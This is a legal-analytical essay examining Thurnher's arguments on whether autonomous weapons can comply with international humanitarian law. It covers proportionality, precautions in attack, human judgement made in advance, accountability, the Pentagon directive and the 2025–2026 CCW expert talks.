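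These findings weaken Schmitt and Thurnher's claim about the tank. They give no evidence that one civilian is a reasonable figure, and another competent officer might choose zero or five. The findings also raise a problem for attacks that humans control. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article about the experiment, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance at all. A machine with a preset limit would at least apply the same number every time, and investigators could check it afterwards, but one officer's unusually permissive view could govern hundreds of attacks. Thurnher's best response is his insistence on very conservative limits. A low enough number would satisfy even strict experts, but it would also confine the weapon to places with very few civilians.

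American commanders used preset civilian casualty cut-off values until the military dropped them from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. General Lloyd Austin was known for giving flexibility to field commanders who wanted to approve an airstrike but were limited by the value. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended the values because they forced commanders to discuss what civilian harm was acceptable before a campaign. Her argument supports part of Thurnher's scheme, although she was talking about values for people to use. An autonomous weapon could have the flexibility Austin gave field commanders only if it could refer the decision to a person.

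### Precautions in attack

An attack can be proportionate and still unlawful, because Article 57 also requires attackers to do what is feasible to keep civilian harm low. They must verify the target and cancel an attack if it becomes clear that it would be disproportionate. They must warn civilians when circumstances permit. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that would endanger civilians less. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm.

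In the 2014 chapter, Thurnher discusses only verification and the choice of weapon. His later chapter in *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018) has a section on each of the five duties. He concludes there that precautions raise "valid concerns", but that using autonomous weapons will probably be lawful in many circumstances.

The 2014 chapter leaves out the duty to cancel an attack, which is a serious omission. Brehm (2019) explains in *Targeting people* that an attacker must be able to assess the expected civilian harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. A preset limit on civilian harm meets part of this requirement, because the weapon abandons an attack if its estimate of the harm rises too high. The limit does not help when the expected harm stays the same but the military advantage falls, as in the example of the collapsing army.

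According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, decision-makers verifying a target need reasonable certainty that it is a military objective. Thurnher thinks the weapon's own recognition ability will often provide this certainty. Otherwise, the force may have to add other sensors. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest first sending an unmanned aircraft to narrow down where the enemy is, so the autonomous weapon is less likely to mistake civilians for soldiers.

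An attacker must do what is "feasible", which Thurnher defines in the usual way as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Using the reconnaissance aircraft might not be feasible if the enemy would probably shoot it down, or if it could save more civilians elsewhere. The test is again what a reasonable attacker would do. A commander cannot skip a check merely because it is inconvenient, but he or she need not accept every risk to make one.

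The rule on choosing the means of attack restricts autonomous weapons more tightly than any other. Suppose a remotely piloted drone could destroy a tank with an expected 0.1 civilian deaths, and the autonomous aircraft with 0.4. Both are below the limit of 1, but if the drone is available, just as likely to succeed and no more dangerous for its operator, the commander must use it. Thurnher's chapter adds that if the autonomous weapon is the feasible option that better protects civilians, the law may require its use. Neither the Insight nor the Harvard article makes this point. It is a sound reading of Article 57, though it applies to weapons a force has available and does not oblige a state to buy autonomous ones.

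Schmitt and Thurnher think this duty should reassure people who want a ban. They admit that it is elastic, and the exception for risk to the operator makes it more so. If any significant risk to a pilot justified using an autonomous weapon, the duty would rarely forbid one when the alternative was a crewed aircraft over a defended city. It would restrict commanders more when the alternative was a drone whose operator was hundreds of miles away.

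Comparing the weapons is also difficult in practice, because the commander has to do it before launch, when nobody may know which targets the autonomous weapon will find. Jonathan Herbach, a legal scholar whom the Harvard article cites, argued that forces should not field autonomous combat robots because they could not judge the chances of avoiding civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher reject this in a footnote without giving reasons. Herbach's conclusion is too broad, since a commander can estimate the likely harm from a weapon that hunts submarines in an empty stretch of sea, but his objection is much stronger for a weapon that searches a town.

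On precautions, Thurnher says that the law should not require autonomous weapons to do "more than is expected of manned or human controlled systems". This is a fair reply to people who demand a machine that never errs. But which precautions are feasible depends on what the attacker can do. A robot can follow the hold-fire order that Thurnher proposed in 2012, a precaution that would be unreasonable to ask of an infantryman, and better sensors make closer checks practicable. Under Thurnher's own definition of "feasible", the law would then require more of the commander who sends the robot.

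## Who makes the legal judgement, when, and who answers for it

Thurnher doubts that machines will soon be able to judge which precautions are feasible or how many civilian deaths would be excessive. Some critics who shared this doubt had concluded that autonomous weapons must be unlawful. Thurnher's central argument in reply is that people will still make these judgements, but earlier, sometimes before the weapon leaves the ground.

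In the 2013 Insight, Thurnher left open how the systems themselves would make such judgements. In the 2014 chapter he assumes that they won't, so the question becomes whether a person can judge well enough in advance.

### Programming and launch

People first exercise judgement when they program the weapon, which may happen while engineers are designing it, shortly before launch, or by radio during the mission. One such judgement is what limits on civilian harm to set in advance. Thurnher regards the weapon's remaining task, checking its measurements against those limits, as an objective calculation.

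Schmitt and Thurnher compare the programmed limits to rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may open fire. Commanders often make these orders stricter than the law, and the two expect the same for autonomous weapons. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out the soldier's own judgement. Schmitt and Thurnher note elsewhere in the article that a commander's order does not excuse a soldier who carries out a plainly unlawful attack. A soldier whose orders permit him to fire can still see that something is wrong and refuse. An autonomous weapon attacks if its criteria are met, so the limits must both define when it may attack and prevent attacks that a soldier should refuse to carry out.

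The other decision comes when a commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander must judge whether the weapon, with the values programmed into it, can perform lawfully in that place. Schmitt and Thurnher call this the "decisive juncture", and the argument depends on it because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the main duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". An engineer who set a limit years earlier did neither. By launching the weapon, the commander adopts the engineer's limit and becomes answerable for it.

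A commander can do this only by finding out what values the weapon uses. That is easy if the value is one civilian per tank, but much harder if the software learned to recognise tanks from thousands of images, because nobody wrote down a rule that the commander could read. It would be harder still with weapons that keep learning, because they might change after the commander has been trained on them.

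Thurnher writes that operators must be "certain" that the weapon is expected to comply with the law, yet he judges their decisions by whether they were reasonable. The two standards conflict less than they seem to, because operators need to be certain only about what to expect, and a sound expectation can still turn out wrong. But a commander reading the chapter for guidance could take "certain" to forbid any risk of error, although Thurnher goes on to ask for a reasonable decision about how much risk to accept.

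He also leaves it unclear whether the law requires a human judgement or only a good one. His main reason for relying on people is that machines cannot make these evaluations, which would no longer hold if a machine became capable enough. But in his conclusion he writes that the human role "cannot be abdicated", which sounds like a rule that would apply however capable machines became. He cites no authority for such a rule. The difference will matter more as artificial intelligence improves, because tests against experienced officers could show that a machine was competent, but no test result would satisfy a rule that the judge must be human.

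### How long a judgement stays good

A judgement made in advance can go out of date. Thurnher argues that the longer the gap between the last human input and the strike, the greater the risk that the battlefield has changed, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use the weapon.

The longer a mission lasts, the more likely it is that civilians will enter an area that was empty at launch. To use an invented figure, if the chance of this is 2 per cent in any given hour, it rises to about 11 per cent over six hours and 38 per cent over 24. Even if the chance were only one in 10,000 each hour, it would reach about 19 per cent for a vessel that hunted submarines for three months, like the American design in the chapter. The weapon might recognise the civilians and hold its fire, but the commander could no longer defend the launch by saying that the area was empty.

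Thurnher sets no maximum time, and a single number would be hard to defend because some places change much faster than others. Schmitt and Thurnher ask how static or dynamic the environment was. Their example is a weapon programmed using an analysis of how people in an area usually move. If those habits change, the weapon will be acting on outdated information.

The kind of target also matters. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank is a military objective by its nature and will almost certainly still be one tomorrow, so a commander could reasonably allow a weapon more time to search for tanks than for vehicles that an army has borrowed.

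Thurnher is inconsistent about when to start measuring elapsed time. He measures from the last human input when discussing judgement, but from launch when discussing responsibility. If a weapon took off twenty hours ago and its operator adjusted its limits ten minutes ago, the first measure gives ten minutes and the second gives twenty hours. The last input is the better starting point as long as the operator knew what was happening on the ground, because new limits sent without new information shorten the measured time without reducing the risk.

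In his 2012 article, Thurnher relied more on the ability to intervene. He wanted every such weapon to have a human override, and he wanted commanders to be able to quickly recall any weapon they could not reprogram while it was deployed. He also warned that requiring human approval would achieve little if the operator was "merely a rubber stamp". The chapter does not require an override. Thurnher says only that regular reports to an operator who can adjust the weapon would lower the risk, and that this may not always be possible. If a weapon is out of contact, the time rule is nearly all that protects civilians from a change its programmers did not foresee, so it is a real weakness that the chapter gives no method for setting the limit.

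### Whether someone must decide at the moment of attack

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti (2016), in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare*, argue against making the legal judgement in advance. They compare an army's power over the people it may kill with a government agency's power over citizens. Administrative law commonly forbids officials to bind themselves to a fixed rule and refuse to consider individual cases. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that a decision to kill calls for at least as much consideration, and that an army cannot give it by programming a weapon beforehand. This objection would apply to Thurnher's scheme even if the programmed limits were very cautious.

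The comparison is more persuasive for civilians than for enemy soldiers. The law generally lets an army attack soldiers because they are soldiers, without considering each one individually, unless they have surrendered or are out of the fight. Additional Protocol I also does not explicitly require anyone to exercise fresh discretion at the moment of every strike. But the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful gives Lieblich and Benvenisti some support, since a person or system must be able to notice that the attack is unlawful.

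Merel Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) offers a reply in its account of how armed forces plan an air attack. Before the pilot takes off, staff study the target, estimate the civilian harm and choose the weapon, and a commander approves the plan. The pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb may depend almost entirely on judgements others made earlier. If the law required a fresh judgement at the moment of impact, it would forbid much ordinary bombing. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which can also spend a long time in the air after launch.

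Ekelhof's account shows that early judgement is normal, but the people in her example know which building they are attacking, while the users of an autonomous weapon may know only what kind of thing it will attack. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired expert talks on these weapons in Geneva, made almost the same distinction in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He distinguished a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified from a class of targets within which the system itself determines what to engage. Under the working definition he was explaining, only the second kind of targeting makes a weapon autonomous.

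So the cruise missile is a good precedent for an autonomous weapon sent against one known tank column, but a poor one for a weapon that searches a province for any tank it can find. In the second case, the commander has judged a general policy for attacking tanks, but not each individual attack, such as one on a tank beside a house. That may be enough in a desert, where the attacks will resemble one another. Lieblich and Benvenisti have the better argument where each attack is likely to raise a different problem.

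### Who can be punished, and for what

Thurnher changed his mind about responsibility, or at least his answer to the critics. In 2012 he wrote that the law of armed conflict does not require a human to be personally accountable for every mistake or violation. He called the wish to find a culprit "visceral" and said that the state would probably answer for any breach. He compared the situation to a sophisticated mine wrongly exploding and injuring a civilian. That comparison was awkward for an opponent of a ban on autonomous weapons, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines, partly for the harm they do to civilians.

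According to the Harvard article and the chapter, individuals are responsible. Someone who deliberately programs a weapon to commit war crimes is liable for them, as is someone who sends a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into an area where civilians are likely to be. Their superiors are also liable if they knew or should have known about the crime and did not try to stop it. Schmitt and Thurnher add that a superior who learns of the crime only afterwards must act to hold the culprits accountable.

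Thurnher's answer in this chapter is better than the one he gave in 2012. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for and prosecute people who commit the gravest breaches, and the chapter cites one of the articles that impose this duty. His answer also refutes the claim that nobody can be responsible merely because a machine selected the target, though it does not show how often anybody would be responsible.

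In a hypothetical case, a commander sends an autonomous aircraft for six hours into a district that reconnaissance has shown to be empty. A line of tractors carrying families then enters the district. The software, which had passed demanding tests, classifies the tractors as armoured vehicles, and the aircraft attacks, killing twelve people. The programmers were careful and the commander's decision was reasonable, so none of them has committed a crime. The state may not be responsible either, because a reasonable mistake may not break the law. Autonomy does not create this gap in accountability, since the same would be true if a pilot had made the same reasonable mistake. But it could make the gap harder to accept, because there would be no pilot for the victims' relatives to question.

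Suppose the commander left the aircraft there for 24 hours despite reports that residents were returning. The commander seems to be responsible for this unreasonable decision under Thurnher's scheme, but it was not necessarily a crime. Under the general rule in Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, people are criminally responsible only if they mean to cause the harm or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who carelessly hoped that no one would be harmed may have done neither. Thurnher's statement that "any human recklessness" will trigger the existing mechanisms for dealing with war crimes is therefore too broad, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did accept recklessness in a case about attacks on civilians.

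The lower standard for superiors, that they "should have known" about a crime, applies only when a subordinate has committed one. A machine cannot commit a crime, so if no programmer or operator is guilty, the commander cannot be held responsible under this standard either.

A state can be responsible for a violation even if no one had a guilty mind, and Article 91 of the Protocol makes it liable to pay compensation if the case demands. The state can also discipline a careless officer under its own military law. The chapter's section on responsibility leaves out the state. Thurnher's position would have been stronger if he had added individual responsibility to his 2012 argument for state responsibility instead of replacing it, although a family suing a foreign state over a wartime attack would still face formidable obstacles.

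### What governments require and propose

American policy was already stricter about time than the chapter. Schmitt and Thurnher quote at length the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to make a weapon complete its attacks within a period consistent with the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, stop or seek further human input. Somebody therefore has to decide on that period. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, it added limits on the geographic area.

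Both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Neither requires a person to approve each target, so the phrase allows for Thurnher's early judgements. The directive is a policy, so it binds the United States only as long as the Pentagon keeps it.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the expert group in the Geneva talks under the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, a human should assess the legal obligations, and states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out on its own. Thurnher had suggested that limits on area and time might help with proportionality, and the draft made them measures that states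 should take. Its cap on the number of attacks would also help with the case of the aircraft that destroys ten tanks in succession, each within its limit on civilian harm.

By July 2026, according to the ICRC, the draft also prohibited using a weapon whose effects its users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. A weapon that kept learning after its users last tested it would be hard to reconcile with that rule. But the drafters had removed a provision that limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and had not banned targeting people. The ICRC asked for both the limit and the ban. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using the weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

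The group also discussed responsibility. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the draft's statement that states cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. Thurnher would agree with this. He would probably not accept the coalition's further claim that responsibility means little without meaningful human control over the weapon, since he thinks that programming and launching it are enough. The experts had not settled this point. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported the same month that, according to In den Bosch, some participants wanted new rules to bridge "supposed accountability gaps", while existing law places obligations on states and individuals.

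The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Its chair later said, in remarks transcribed by the UN, that the group had adopted its final report by consensus. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

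States agreed on the report's wording but not on what it required. Shortly before the report was adopted, Turkey stated its own interpretation, according to the United Nations transcript. It understood that the terms "control" and "human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control of a weapon. It also read a paragraph on human control as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand. This is very close to Thurnher's argument, which would allow a government to commit to human control and still launch a weapon that will choose its own targets.

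On 21 November 2026, the states in the convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules, and a proposal by seven countries to start negotiating a rulebook failed. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

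Thurnher was right that states would not agree on a pre-emptive ban, and the opposition of large arms producers fits his view that the weapons offer armies too much to give up. The prediction was fairly safe, because the forum works by consensus and a single country can block an agreement. He did not foresee how many governments would want new binding rules of some kind. Their support for such rules suggests that they do not share his confidence that the law will "adapt and evolve as needed". It may also be too late for a truly pre-emptive ban. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflict zones.
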